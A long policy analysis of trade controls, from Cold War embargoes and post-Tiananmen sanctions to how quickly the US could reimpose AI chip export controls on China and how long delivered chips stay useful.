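European officials had an obvious complaint about fairness. Reagan had lifted the embargo on grain, the one export in which American sellers dominated the Soviet market, and then asked Europe to give up equipment sales that mattered more to its industries. His officials also gave at least five reasons for the sanctions, from protesting martial law to depriving Moscow of foreign currency, so it was hard to say what the Soviet Union would have had to do to end them.

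Some US intelligence supported the administration's claim to have delayed the pipeline. OTA accepted that this was possible but thought the delay was hard to measure, because large Soviet projects usually ran late anyway. Existing pipelines also had spare capacity, so Western Europe could receive more gas even if the new one was late.

The lasting commercial harm was to Caterpillar, an American maker of pipe-laying machines. Before Carter placed the first controls on oil and gas equipment in 1978, Caterpillar had 85% of the Soviet market and its Japanese rival Komatsu had 15%. Caterpillar told Congress that these shares had reversed by 1983. Komatsu had added capacity to meet the Soviet demand, and in March 1983 it announced an order for 500 machines worth $210 million. The American government had lifted its ban by then, but Caterpillar expected its loss of market share to be permanent.

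### Did the controls raise Soviet costs?

Critics of the embargoes say they failed because allied companies replaced the American sales and because Soviet industry had already absorbed the technology it needed. The first reason is well supported. In 1979, American high-technology exports to the Soviet Union were worth $183 million, about a tenth of the value of the advanced machinery that West Germany, France and Japan together sold there. With so small a share of the trade, the US could not do much damage by withdrawing alone.

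The claim about absorption holds for the grinders but not for Soviet industry in general. Gustafson found that Soviet engineers learned well from foreign technology in fields where they were already strong, chiefly military ones, but poorly in the weaker civilian industries that received most of the imports. The CIA's *Significance of Soviet Acquisition of Western Technology* likewise describes Western machines that often did not fit with Soviet equipment or materials. The grinder project succeeded after the country's top planning bodies took it up and gave it extra money, help that most civilian factories could not count on.

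Gustafson did not recommend wider controls, although the Soviet Union's poor absorption of imported technology should have made a cutoff more effective. A factory that cannot improve on an imported machine has to buy the next model too, and it falls behind if nobody will sell it one. But he thought the Soviet economic system held back innovation far more than any Western embargo could, and that broad controls would considerably damage US relations with allies for a small and uncertain gain.

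Defenders of the controls estimated that the Soviet Union paid up to $1 billion extra for replacement grain, although it also bought some of its grain at lower prices. The CIA told Congress in 1982 that Western technology had saved the Soviet military hundreds of millions of dollars and years of development time, which suggests how much money and time it might have lost without that technology. The Soviet Union could steal or smuggle what it could not buy, but OTA thought this a poor substitute. A thief does not get the training and later models that a supplier can provide, and so has to work out how to use the design and then steal the next one.

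OTA judged controls by whether they made technology slower and more expensive to obtain, since it found few Western technologies that the Soviet Union could not eventually have produced itself. The tighter COCOM policy probably had some success by that standard, because the allies applied it too. Its effects are also the hardest to see, because OTA was writing little more than three years after the invasion, too soon to tell how far Soviet industry would fall behind without the machines it couldn't buy. The American embargoes on grain and pipeline equipment raised Soviet costs for a year or two at most, and OTA doubted that they had made a real economic difference. Nothing in the record suggests that the Soviet Union lost a capability it had gained during the 1970s.

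OTA concluded that trade pressure needs either a near-monopoly or the cooperation of the other suppliers. The United States is closer to a monopoly in AI chips than it was in truck engines or grain, so the phosphate embargo may be the better guide. American producers made about 90% of the world's superphosphoric acid, the concentrated liquid that the Soviet Union had been buying. By the end of 1980 the Soviet Union had replaced about 5% of the lost supply with acid from a Belgian company and another 50% with raw phosphate rock from Morocco and Mexico. The rock was corrosive and needed processing, but it could still be made into fertiliser. China could respond to a chip cutoff similarly, by running larger numbers of weaker Chinese chips and spending more on electricity and engineering. The cost would depend on how many of these chips its factories could make by then, after years of relief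 in which to improve.

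## Which US controls on China came back after Tiananmen, and which lasted?

The United States relaxed its controls on technology trade with China through the 1980s, while restricting the same kind of trade with the Soviet Union. The relaxation stopped in June 1989, when Chinese troops killed or wounded hundreds and perhaps thousands of people while crushing the protests around Tiananmen Square. President George H. W. Bush stopped arms sales to China on 5 June, and Congress later wrote the ban into law. But neither Bush nor Congress restored the controls that earlier presidents had relaxed on dual-use goods, the category that includes AI chips.

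### The opening of the 1980s

In April 1980 the Commerce Department took China out of the licensing group it shared with the Warsaw Pact countries. On 23 November 1983 the department moved China again, to Country Group V, which included Britain and France. But Group V was a catch-all that also contained Syria and Iran, as OTA's *Technology Transfer to China* (1987) points out, and China was the only country in it whose purchases were still subject to COCOM review.

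In late 1985 COCOM's members made a more useful change by enlarging the "green zone", a set of goods that they expected to approve for China, and no longer reviewing one another's sales of them. The Commerce Department could then usually approve such a sale alone, in a few weeks. By early 1986 the zone covered certain items in 27 categories, including computers, lasers and equipment for making chips. Applications to sell goods outside the zone still went to other agencies and often to COCOM, and in December 1986 they were taking more than 200 days on average.

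The United States approved export licences for China worth $374 million in 1980, $5.5 billion in 1985 and $3.4 billion in 1986. Computers made up about 80% of the 1986 total. Companies do not ship everything they have a licence for, so actual trade was probably smaller.

President Reagan opened commercial arms sales to China in 1981 and government-to-government sales in 1984. Under the Peace Pearl programme, the United States agreed to provide modern avionics (aircraft electronics) for China's F-8 fighter. China signed few other contracts, apparently because it could not afford many foreign weapons and preferred to import the technology to make its own.

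In October 1987 Reagan halted further relaxation of controls on high-technology exports to China in response to Chinese sales of Silkworm anti-ship missiles to Iran, but he left earlier relaxations in place. The Congressional Research Service's *China* (1997), a chronology of American sanctions, records that his administration lifted the halt in March 1988, once it was satisfied that China was not selling the missiles to Iran.

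### What Bush and Congress took back

On 5 June 1989, Bush suspended all arms sales to China and military exchanges with it. He also suspended licences for three American-made satellites due to launch on Chinese rockets, and opposed further relaxation of COCOM's export controls on China. He soon made exceptions. By 7 July, the State Department had allowed the sale of four Boeing 757 airliners with navigation systems that China could convert to military use. In October, the administration let Chinese officers return to two American sites where they had worked on the F-8 fighter.

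Congress put most of these measures into law, and added others, on 16 February 1990 in section 902 of the Foreign Relations Authorization Act (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 101-246*, 1990). The Senate had passed the bill 98 to 0 (Voteview, *101st Congress > Senate > Vote 314*, 1990), but the bill also funded the State Department, so the vote is a poor measure of support for the sanctions. The table shows the status of section 902's seven parts in October 1997, when the Congressional Research Service listed the sanctions then in force. It also notes two activities that had resumed by the time of a 2003 report by the Service.

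| What section 902 restricted | What became of the restriction |
| --- | --- |
| New insurance and finance for American investors from the Overseas Private Investment Corporation, a government agency | In force in 1997 |
| New spending in China by the Trade and Development Program, which promotes American exports | In force in 1997, but funding had resumed by 2003 |
| Licences for arms and other goods on the US Munitions List | In force in 1997, with waivers for some goods |
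| Licences for crime control and detection equipment | In force in 1997 |
| Exports of American satellites for launch on Chinese rockets | In force in 1997, but presidents waived it repeatedly |
| Nuclear exports and cooperation | In force in 1997, but cooperation had resumed by 2003 |
| Further relaxation of COCOM's controls | The duty to oppose higher performance limits expired after six months |

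The president could end any of these restrictions by reporting to Congress that China had made progress on political reform or that ending the restriction was in the national interest. Congress did not have to agree. Only the nuclear restrictions had further conditions, including a certification that China was not helping other countries acquire nuclear weapons.

The COCOM clause is the closest to chip controls, and it dealt only with future relaxation. Congress knew the earlier relaxation was still in place. In section 901, it suggested that the president consult COCOM about "the current favorable treatment" of high-technology exports to China if repression deepened. A U.S. House committee chaired by Christopher Cox later found that COCOM's members made no further concessions specifically for China after Tiananmen. Like Reagan in 1987, they had frozen the controls where they were. OTA had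 written in 1987 that if China became hostile, "the present system can adapt to the change". The system probably could have adapted, but the governments that ran it chose not to return to the 1980 rules.

### Contracts from before the ban

In December 1992, a month before leaving office, Bush waived the arms ban so that the United States could finish four military programmes it had interrupted. China had paid for the equipment before June 1989. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, valued the equipment at $36.3 million in *China Military Imports From the United States and the European Union* (1998). Between 1993 and 1995 China received two modified F-8 fuselages, four sets of avionics, four torpedoes and two radars for locating artillery. It also received components for an ammunition plant whose main equipment had arrived before the ban. Bush said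 in the waiver that the deliveries would add little to China's military capability and would make China more likely to cooperate against the spread of weapons.

European governments, which had declared their own arms embargo in June 1989, also honoured old contracts. France delivered ship-to-air missiles and Italy delivered air-to-air missiles, apparently under agreements made before the embargo. France had also licensed Chinese factories to build two types of helicopter, which they kept building. China imported or built between 65 and 105 of these helicopters, about 40 of them after 1989, and its navy used 25 of them to form an anti-submarine force. China also copied the French missile, which made it less dependent on France.

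Chinese engineers could not copy everything. GAO described their record with foreign weapons as mixed. OTA reported that a Chinese factory had never managed to produce the British Spey jet engine, even though Britain had transferred the technology.

### How the satellite ban gave way

In November 1989 Congress passed a separate ban on licences for launching American satellites on Chinese rockets. Bush waived it on 19 December for three licences worth about $300 million in business to American companies. In April 1991 he waived section 902 for two more projects but refused to license American parts for Dong Fang Hong 3, a Chinese communications satellite. The White House explained that Chinese companies involved in the project were a proliferation concern, and in May it announced it would grant no new satellite waivers.

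On 11 September 1992 Bush told Congress that he was waiving the restrictions for six projects, including Dong Fang Hong 3 (White House, 1992). The refusal may have had some effect, since China had by then promised in writing to follow international guidelines on missile exports. In August 1993, however, the United States again found that China had shipped missile equipment to Pakistan.

GAO counted 11 waivers covering 21 satellite projects by the spring of 1998, and the Cox committee later counted 13 waivers. The satellites went into orbit, so China had little chance to take them apart. The greater risk was the technical help that came with the launches. The committee found that the American manufacturers Hughes and Loral passed rocket know-how to China without the required licences after three launches failed in 1992, 1995 and 1996, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's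 Technology Acquisitions*. It concluded that this had made Chinese rockets more reliable and could help China build better ballistic missiles. Hughes and Boeing agreed in 2003 to pay a $32 million civil penalty.

In February 1998, while investigators were still looking into the earlier help, President Clinton issued a waiver for another Loral satellite. That autumn Congress required a detailed justification for every future satellite waiver and moved satellite licensing from the Commerce Department back to the State Department, effective March 1999 (Congressional Research Service, 2002). The satellite rules became stricter almost a decade after Tiananmen, because of a scandal over missile technology.

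### Dual-use goods after the freeze

A freeze on performance limits becomes stricter over time because ordinary computers keep getting faster. The 1989 freeze might have had a real effect if it had lasted. But in September 1991 COCOM shortened its control list for everyone, and the Commerce Department relaxed its rules for China along with those for the Soviet Union. COCOM closed on 31 March 1994.

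The limits on computers rose fastest. In December 1993 the Commerce Department allowed companies to send China computers capable of 67 million theoretical operations per second without an individual licence. In January 1996 it raised the limit to 2,000 million, and to 7,000 million for civilian buyers. The limit had risen about thirtyfold, or a hundredfold for civilian buyers, in just over two years. Some of that increase only kept pace with advances in the industry, but the US government had also licensed a Cray supercomputer for China over the Defense Department's objections.

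The government also left more of the checking to sellers. In 1994 it created a general licence that let companies ship many telecommunications products to civilian users in China, but the companies had to decide which users were civilian. GAO found that this was particularly difficult because the Chinese military was involved in so many businesses.

### Where China bought its weapons

Russia supplied 72% of the $5.3 billion in military goods that China imported between 1990 and 1996, and the Middle East supplied 17%. The United States and Western Europe together supplied less than 9%, and most of that was American satellites and encryption equipment. These GAO figures overstate the American share because GAO counted the value of commercial licences rather than of deliveries.

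After losing most of an electronics upgrade for the F-8, China arranged to buy about 50 Su-27 fighters from Russia, along with a licence to build more. GAO compared the Su-27 to the American F-15. Russia also agreed to sell China destroyers and submarines, and Israel helped it develop a new fighter. Western governments kept the arms embargo, but Russia and Israel were selling China more lethal weapons than European countries had.

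### Why did the arms embargo last?

Differences in legal force do not explain which controls lasted. The bans on arms and satellites were in the same section of the same law and had the same waiver, but presidents used it far more freely for satellites. Europe's arms embargo was a political declaration that any member could legally ignore, yet GAO found no sign that any member had agreed to sell China lethal weapons after 1989.

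The wording of the law affected which controls lasted. Between 1992 and 1996 the government moved commercial encryption equipment and commercial satellites from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. Section 902 had covered encryption equipment only because it was on the Munitions List, so after the move companies could sell it to China without a presidential waiver. Satellites still needed a waiver because the law named them separately. Officials also moved some jet-engine technology and night-vision equipment to the Commerce Department. As a result, the arms embargo covered less in 1998 than in 1990, although Congress had not voted to narrow it.

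The embargo's narrow scope and low commercial cost probably did more to preserve it, though the two are hard to separate. American arms sales to China had been small, whereas licences for dual-use goods were worth billions. From 1990 to April 1998, the State Department approved $313 million in commercial licences for Munitions List goods, including $237 million for satellites and related equipment and $63 million for encryption. For weapons, Bush's waiver only allowed old orders to be completed.

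Europe's embargo held best where it covered only a few items. Britain interpreted it as covering lethal weapons and a few other items, and in 1996 agreed to sell China an airborne radar. According to a Congressional Research Service report, EU governments called the embargo weak and largely symbolic when they later considered ending it, but the Bush administration and members of Congress strongly opposed lifting it.

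Clinton's trade policy followed the same pattern. In May 1993 he made the next renewal of China's normal tariff rates depend on human rights. A year later he renewed them anyway and dropped the condition. At the same time he banned imports of Chinese munitions and ammunition, a much smaller measure that was still in force in 1997.

The availability of other suppliers seems to have mattered only where American companies had a lot of business to lose. Washington kept its arms embargo even though China could buy from Russia, but it relaxed controls on dual-use goods, where American companies had many foreign competitors. Meijer studied these decisions in *Trading with the Enemy*, using declassified documents and 199 interviews. In a related paper, Meijer argues that the United States became less able to control the spread of defence-related technology to China after the Cold War, and that this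 led more people in Washington to reconsider how much trade to give up for security.

The 1989 sanctions were a protest against a massacre, and refusing to arm the soldiers responsible was an obvious way to protest. If China broke an AI agreement, the other members would have a more direct reason to restrict chips. But in the 1990s, even controls imposed for a direct reason did not always last. The United States twice imposed two-year sanctions on Chinese organisations for spreading missile technology, in June 1991 and August 1993. It waived the first after nine months and the second after fourteen, each time after China made a promise about missile exports.

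AI chips resemble the computers of the 1990s more than the torpedoes, because they have many civilian buyers and earn their makers a lot of money. A law that named them, as section 902 named satellites, would prevent officials from lifting the controls by moving the chips to another list. If the law also copied section 902's waiver, a president could still approve sales one at a time.

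## How fast can US law reimpose chip controls?

BIS can legally stop new sales of AI chips to China within a day, without a vote in Congress, a court's permission or advance warning. Since April 2025 it has used several of its fastest methods against China, so there are recent timings for them. It suspended or reversed some of those measures within weeks.

BIS can issue rules faster than most American agencies. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites comments, publishes a final version and waits at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law that gives BIS its main powers, exempts the bureau from the requirements for notice, public comment and a delayed effective date, according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026),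 a rule that relies on the exemption.

### Letters and licences

The quickest instrument is an "is-informed" letter, in which BIS tells a company that specified exports now need a licence. BIS does not have to publish anything, and the requirement can bind the company as soon as it receives the letter. The export regulations let BIS send these letters when it sees an unacceptable risk that goods will reach a forbidden user or use.

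On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits then in force. Five days later the government said the requirement would last indefinitely, and Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. In July Nvidia said officials had promised to grant licences. BIS could let sales resume by approving applications, without withdrawing the requirement, and could have stopped them again by refusing later applications.

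The letters on chip-design software were in force for an even shorter time, less than six weeks. Cadence received one on 23 May 2025, and its rival Synopsys received one on 29 May. BIS withdrew the requirement on 2 July as part of a bargain over Chinese minerals.

A BIS letter binds only the company that receives it. This limit matters little for the newest AI chips, because Nvidia and AMD make most of the American ones. But distributors and server makers may hold their own stocks, and BIS would have to write to each of them or issue a general rule to cover those chips.

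If China's relief took the form of licences, BIS could also cancel them. Its regulations allow it to revise, suspend or revoke any licence without notice. On 7 May 2024 it revoked some of Intel's licences to supply the Chinese company Huawei, with immediate effect. Qualcomm lost licences to supply Huawei at the same time.

Current sales of the H200 depend on licences of this kind. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review but kept the licence requirement. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must score below 21,000 on BIS's measure of total processing performance (TPP) and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements* (2026). An H200 scores about 15,800 and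 has a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. BIS still presumes denial for more powerful chips.

By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) notes that it was unclear how many had shipped. Revoking the licences would stop any chips that had not yet shipped. To keep that option valuable, negotiators could approve sales in small batches, so that China always had more chips to lose if the US refused the next batch.

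### Rules and lists

BIS can bind every seller at once by issuing an interim final rule, which takes effect before BIS collects comments on it. Section 1753 of the 2018 act lets BIS regulate exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. BIS used this method in December 2024 for new controls on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory. The rules took effect on 2 December, three days before the Federal Register, the government's official journal, published them, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. Companies had until 31 December to comply with the rules for some items.

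BIS announced 140 additions to the Entity List at the same time, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024). Section 1754 of the act authorises the list, and a committee of officials from several departments decides who goes on it. The committee can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. If China's relief included taking companies off the list, putting them back would need fewer votes than removing them did.

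The list is a poor substitute for a general control because it names particular organisations, whose owners can set up new ones. BIS tried to address this with its Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025 and restricted any company at least half-owned by listed organisations. BIS suspended the rule six weeks later, after trade talks with China.

### A control with a return date

The suspension was to last one year, and BIS had already written the instructions for restoring the rule on 10 November 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025). The restrictions would return unless officials acted. This was a kind of domestic snapback, triggered by a date rather than by Chinese behaviour.

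The restrictions did not return because on 5 November 2026 BIS filed a short rule extending their suspension to 10 January 2027, in line with the wider trade truce. BIS used the same exemption from notice and comment that lets it impose controls quickly. As of early December the restrictions are still suspended, and they will return in January unless BIS acts again, as Dechert explained in *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026).

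In the Iran deal, Britain could insist on the return of sanctions even if Russia and China objected. Under the Affiliates Rule, by contrast, the administration that granted the relief also decides whether to extend it, so officials can postpone the return date if they want to. But they have to do so publicly, which may be harder to defend after a Chinese breach than leaving the relief in place by doing nothing.

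Officials can also decline to enforce a control that is still law. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, and gave companies until 15 May to comply. The new administration told enforcement officers not to apply it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, and BIS did not formally repeal it until November 2026. A snapback clause could likewise put a control back into law without stopping any shipments, if officials did not enforce it.

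### The November 2026 rule

BIS released its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The rule covers foreign data centres that rent computing to Chinese companies. Those companies could not lawfully buy Nvidia's best chips, but they could use ones located in countries such as Malaysia over the internet.

The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS sets that amount at 12 million "aggregate TPP". A chip's TPP is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on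 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 758 H200s.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work across several buildings, because BIS adds up the computing in data centres that share resources and workloads.

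Earlier chip controls applied mainly when someone shipped a chip or handed it to someone else. Under the November rule, a change in what a chip is used for can count as a transfer within the country, even if nobody moves it. Suppose a Malaysian operator buys 5,000 H200s for local customers and later rents 1,000 of them to Alibaba. The operator now needs an American licence, although it still owns the chips and hasn't moved them. The rule applies to whoever holds the chips, including a company that had no part in importing them.

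Operators that already had Chinese customers get 90 days to obtain a licence. They must hold it by 17 February 2027, and applying is not enough, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). BIS will judge applications case by case. It made an exception for "commercial recommender systems", such as software that suggests products to online shoppers, if the exporter reports the arrangement. The 90-day provision applies to data centres that provide a "significant" volume of computing, but BIS did not define "significant" in that provision, and lawyers disagree about how the provision fits with the rest of the rule.

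Some companies seem to have reacted before any licence decision. The day after the rule took effect, the Malaysian arm of Damac, a Dubai data-centre operator, gave up a deposit and cancelled a $49 million land purchase it had announced four days earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. A person familiar with the matter told the Journal that Damac provides infrastructure to Alibaba. Damac did not comment, so its reasons are unconfirmed. Some operators in the region had already written contracts that let them cut off Chinese customers if American export rules changed.

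The remote-access rule took effect three days after its release, but Washington took much longer to issue it. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 and took 18 months to issue a replacement, while Chinese companies rented computing openly. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the new rule and directed its release, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it. After a Chinese breach, officials could spend far longer arguing over whether to reimpose controls than BIS would need to reimpose them.

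### Why the same rule would not work inside China

In theory, BIS could similarly require a licence for new uses of chips that Chinese companies had imported lawfully during the years of relief, because those chips remain subject to American rules after delivery. But it would have little means of making the owners comply.

A Malaysian operator has good reasons to obey, because it wants to buy Nvidia's next chips and attract American customers, and it risks fines, criminal charges or a place on the Entity List if it refuses. Local governments generally let American officers inspect sites because they also want American business. A Chinese operator would already have lost its supply of new chips when the controls returned, and its government would probably tell it to keep the old ones running. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 also forbids organisations to carry out foreign measures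 that discriminate against Chinese companies. BIS could threaten operators with a US trade ban or target their business abroad, but it could not recover the chips or switch them off.

Reimposed controls may come too late even for chips that have not reached the mainland. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Under those rules, the roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November had already left for China. Their owners might need permission to transfer them to a different buyer, but revoking the export licence would not bring them back.

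If China rents computing power in data centres abroad, the US can easily cut off that access only while the operator has American business to lose. This would be harder if a Chinese company owned the data centre, or if the data centre were in a country willing to defy the US government.

### What could hold up a return?

BIS usually grants a grace period for goods in transit, which was 30 days in the November rule. It does so as a matter of policy, so it could leave the period out, and might if it suspected that Chinese buyers had rushed orders through before a planned withdrawal.

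Existing contracts are a smaller obstacle to reimposing controls than the farm lobby made them in the 1980s. The November rule has no exemption for customers who signed before it, so an operator without a licence must stop the service even if its contract has years left. The customer may then sue for damages. Some Southeast Asian contracts have termination clauses that settle who bears that loss, and a joint project could require such clauses in every contract made under its relief from the controls.

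Lawsuits are unlikely to delay chip export controls. The 2018 act exempts export controls from ordinary judicial review as well as from notice and comment. Changji Esquel, a textile company in Xinjiang, tried to overturn its 2020 listing on the Entity List. In 2022 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the listing, holding that the company could argue only that the government had clearly exceeded its powers.

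That argument would be stronger against the rule on rented computing. BIS had backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it power over cloud services, apparently because it thought it lacked that power. The bill has not become law, and WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the new rule. BIS also claims that an October 2023 rule already made some rental arrangements illegal. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) openly mocks that claim.

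The US therefore has a weaker legal basis for controlling rented computing than for controlling chip sales. If a court struck down the rule, BIS could still refuse to license new chips for the data centre, since that is plainly an export matter. But it might no longer be able to make a foreign operator cut off Chinese customers it wanted to keep. Passing the Remote Access Security Act before any relief began would remove most of this doubt.

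The agreement itself could cause the longest delay. American law would not normally make BIS wait for an international panel to rule on a violation, but the United States might promise to wait, and China would surely ask it to. The Iran deal's dispute procedure could take up to 35 days, or longer if the parties agreed, before a 30-day period in the Security Council began. If China were importing 500,000 chips a year, it would receive about 89,000 more in those 65 days, and probably more if it hurried its orders. The agreement could avoid this by letting suppliers hold back shipments while the panel considers the complaint. A president who ignored the procedure would break a promise to the other members but probably not an American statute, unless Congress had written the procedure into law.

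### What Congress could change

The 2018 act lets the executive branch control chip exports but does not oblige it to respond to a broken AI agreement. Congress could create that obligation by writing the licence requirement for AI chips into a statute. The statute could let the president waive the requirement for, say, six months at a time after certifying that China was keeping to the agreement. If the president did not sign the next waiver, the controls would return without any action by BIS.

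Much of the US sanctions relief for Iran worked roughly this way. Congress left its sanctions in law, and presidents suspended them with waivers that lasted a few months. But a waiver also lets a president continue the relief after a breach, as Bush and Clinton did with satellite launches in the 1990s. Congress could make this harder by requiring the waiver to end automatically if the project's inspectors reported a serious violation or China shut them out. The administration would still have to enforce the controls.

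A promise of a quick vote in Congress would be weaker. The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015 required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying with the nuclear deal. When Trump declined to do so in October 2017, Congress had 60 days to reimpose sanctions by a fast-track vote. It didn't, and sanctions relief continued until Trump ended it in May 2018.

Congress could also intervene while the controls were being eased. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has introduced the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block AI chip exports to China, according to HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026). However, the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot overturn an executive decision by a vote the president cannot veto. If a president wanted to keep allowing chip sales after a Chinese breach, both houses would therefore probably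 need two-thirds majorities to override a veto and stop them.

A Congress that opposed reimposition could protect existing contracts, as it did for farmers in 1982, or abolish the licence requirement. If the president vetoed the change, it would need the same two-thirds majority to override him. It could also weaken enforcement through the budget, because BIS depends on inspectors to find out whether companies obey. In 2025 BIS had only eight export-control officers stationed abroad, one of them in Southeast Asia. According to a US indictment, an officer who went to check a company's Nvidia servers at a warehouse in the region that December saw dummies carrying stickers peeled from the real machines. The company had allegedly sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China. Mint reports that the number of officers should reach 20 by the end of 2026, and could reach 65 a year later if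 Congress approves the money.

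## How long would AI chips already delivered keep their value?

BIS can stop new sales in a day, but the chips already in Chinese data centres would keep running. A chip's physical life ends when it breaks. Its economic life ends when the owner would earn more by using the same electricity and floor space for a newer model. Its strategic value lasts as long as it helps China do something the other members want to prevent, which could be months or many years depending on what that is.

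### Failures and depreciation

In 2024 Meta published one of the few detailed failure records for a large cluster, the 16,384 Nvidia H100s on which it trained its Llama 3 model. Over 54 days, faulty chips interrupted training 148 times, and faults in the chips' memory interrupted it another 72 times. That is about one failure for every 74 chips, or roughly 9% a year. The rate of permanent loss is probably lower, since Meta presumably put some of those chips back into use after a restart or repair.

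Repairs would get harder after a cutoff. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a count of China's chips by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, notes that Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips and that it is unclear how easily other engineers can fix them. Lawfully sold chips would face the same problem if the renewed controls covered parts and service. Chinese operators could then strip broken servers for parts to keep others running, but the number of working chips would slowly fall.

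Depreciation periods are a rough guide to economic life. In 2025 Alphabet spread the cost of its servers over six years and Meta over five and a half, while Amazon cut its period for some servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing so quickly. These are accounting estimates, and they cover ordinary servers as well as AI ones. They also reflect the owner's ability to buy something better. A Chinese company cut off from better chips would keep its old ones long after an American competitor had replaced them, so the cutoff would lengthen the old chips' economic life.

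AI chips stay in use after companies stop training frontier models on them. Companies have trained frontier models on each recent generation of chips for roughly four years, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) by the Institute for Progress (IFP). IFP also found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 still ran mainly on Hopper chips, the generation Nvidia introduced in 2022 with the H100. But IFP expects chips' useful life for frontier training to shorten because Nvidia now releases a new generation about once a year instead of every two or three.

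### How fast a fixed stock falls behind

Nvidia's B200, which reached customers in volume in 2025, has about 2.5 times the performance of the H100. The computing capacity of the world's AI chips has grown much faster, because manufacturers also make more chips each year. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that this capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In a separate analysis, it found that the world's stock tripled in 2025.

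The table illustrates what would happen if China received no more chips after the cutoff, 9% of its imported chips failed each year, and world capacity either tripled or doubled annually. Each year's remaining capacity is the previous year's times 0.91. Its share of the world total is the previous year's share times 0.91, divided by three or by two.

| Years after the cutoff | Capacity left | Share of world capacity, if the world triples yearly | Share of world capacity, if the world doubles yearly |
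| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 100% of the initial share | 100% of the initial share |
| 1 | 91% | 30% | 46% |
| 2 | 83% | 9% | 21% |
| 3 | 75% | 3% | 9% |
| 4 | 69% | 1% | 4% |

If the world's computing capacity tripled each year, China would still have 83% of the capacity it had imported after two years, but that capacity's share of the world total would have fallen to about 9% of its initial level. Chip failures explain very little of this decline, since the share would still fall to 11% of its initial level if no chip ever broke.

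The first American cutoff had a similar effect. By ChinaTalk's count, China bought about 198,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before BIS restricted them in October 2022. Together they have about as much computing power as 62,000 H100s. Even if all of them still worked in April 2026, they would have made up about 2% of China's computing capacity and 0.3% of the world's.

### Do chips really lose their value that quickly?

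A shrinking share would not protect the other members from one dangerous model, because China might need its chips for only a few months to train it. Training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to Epoch AI. An H200 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 500,000 of them running together at 40% of that speed could do the same work in about 29 days. This assumes that China could network them well enough to train one model, which is hard at that scale. But even if training took four times as long, it would finish in about four months, before more than a few per cent of the chips had failed.

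Better algorithms also let a fixed stock of chips do more. Epoch AI found that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Hardware has not improved nearly that fast, so better models and software must account for much of the fall. Other countries benefit from the same progress, so it would not restore China's share of world capacity, but it would let China's existing chips produce capabilities they previously could not. Members who fear a fixed threshold, such as a model that can help design a biological weapon, can therefore expect the old stock to become more dangerous for some time after the cutoff.

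Chinese developers can copy some of that progress directly. The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, yet the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* (2026). One reason is distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If China could still distil American models after leaving the project, its models would probably fall behind more slowly than its share of computing power shrank.

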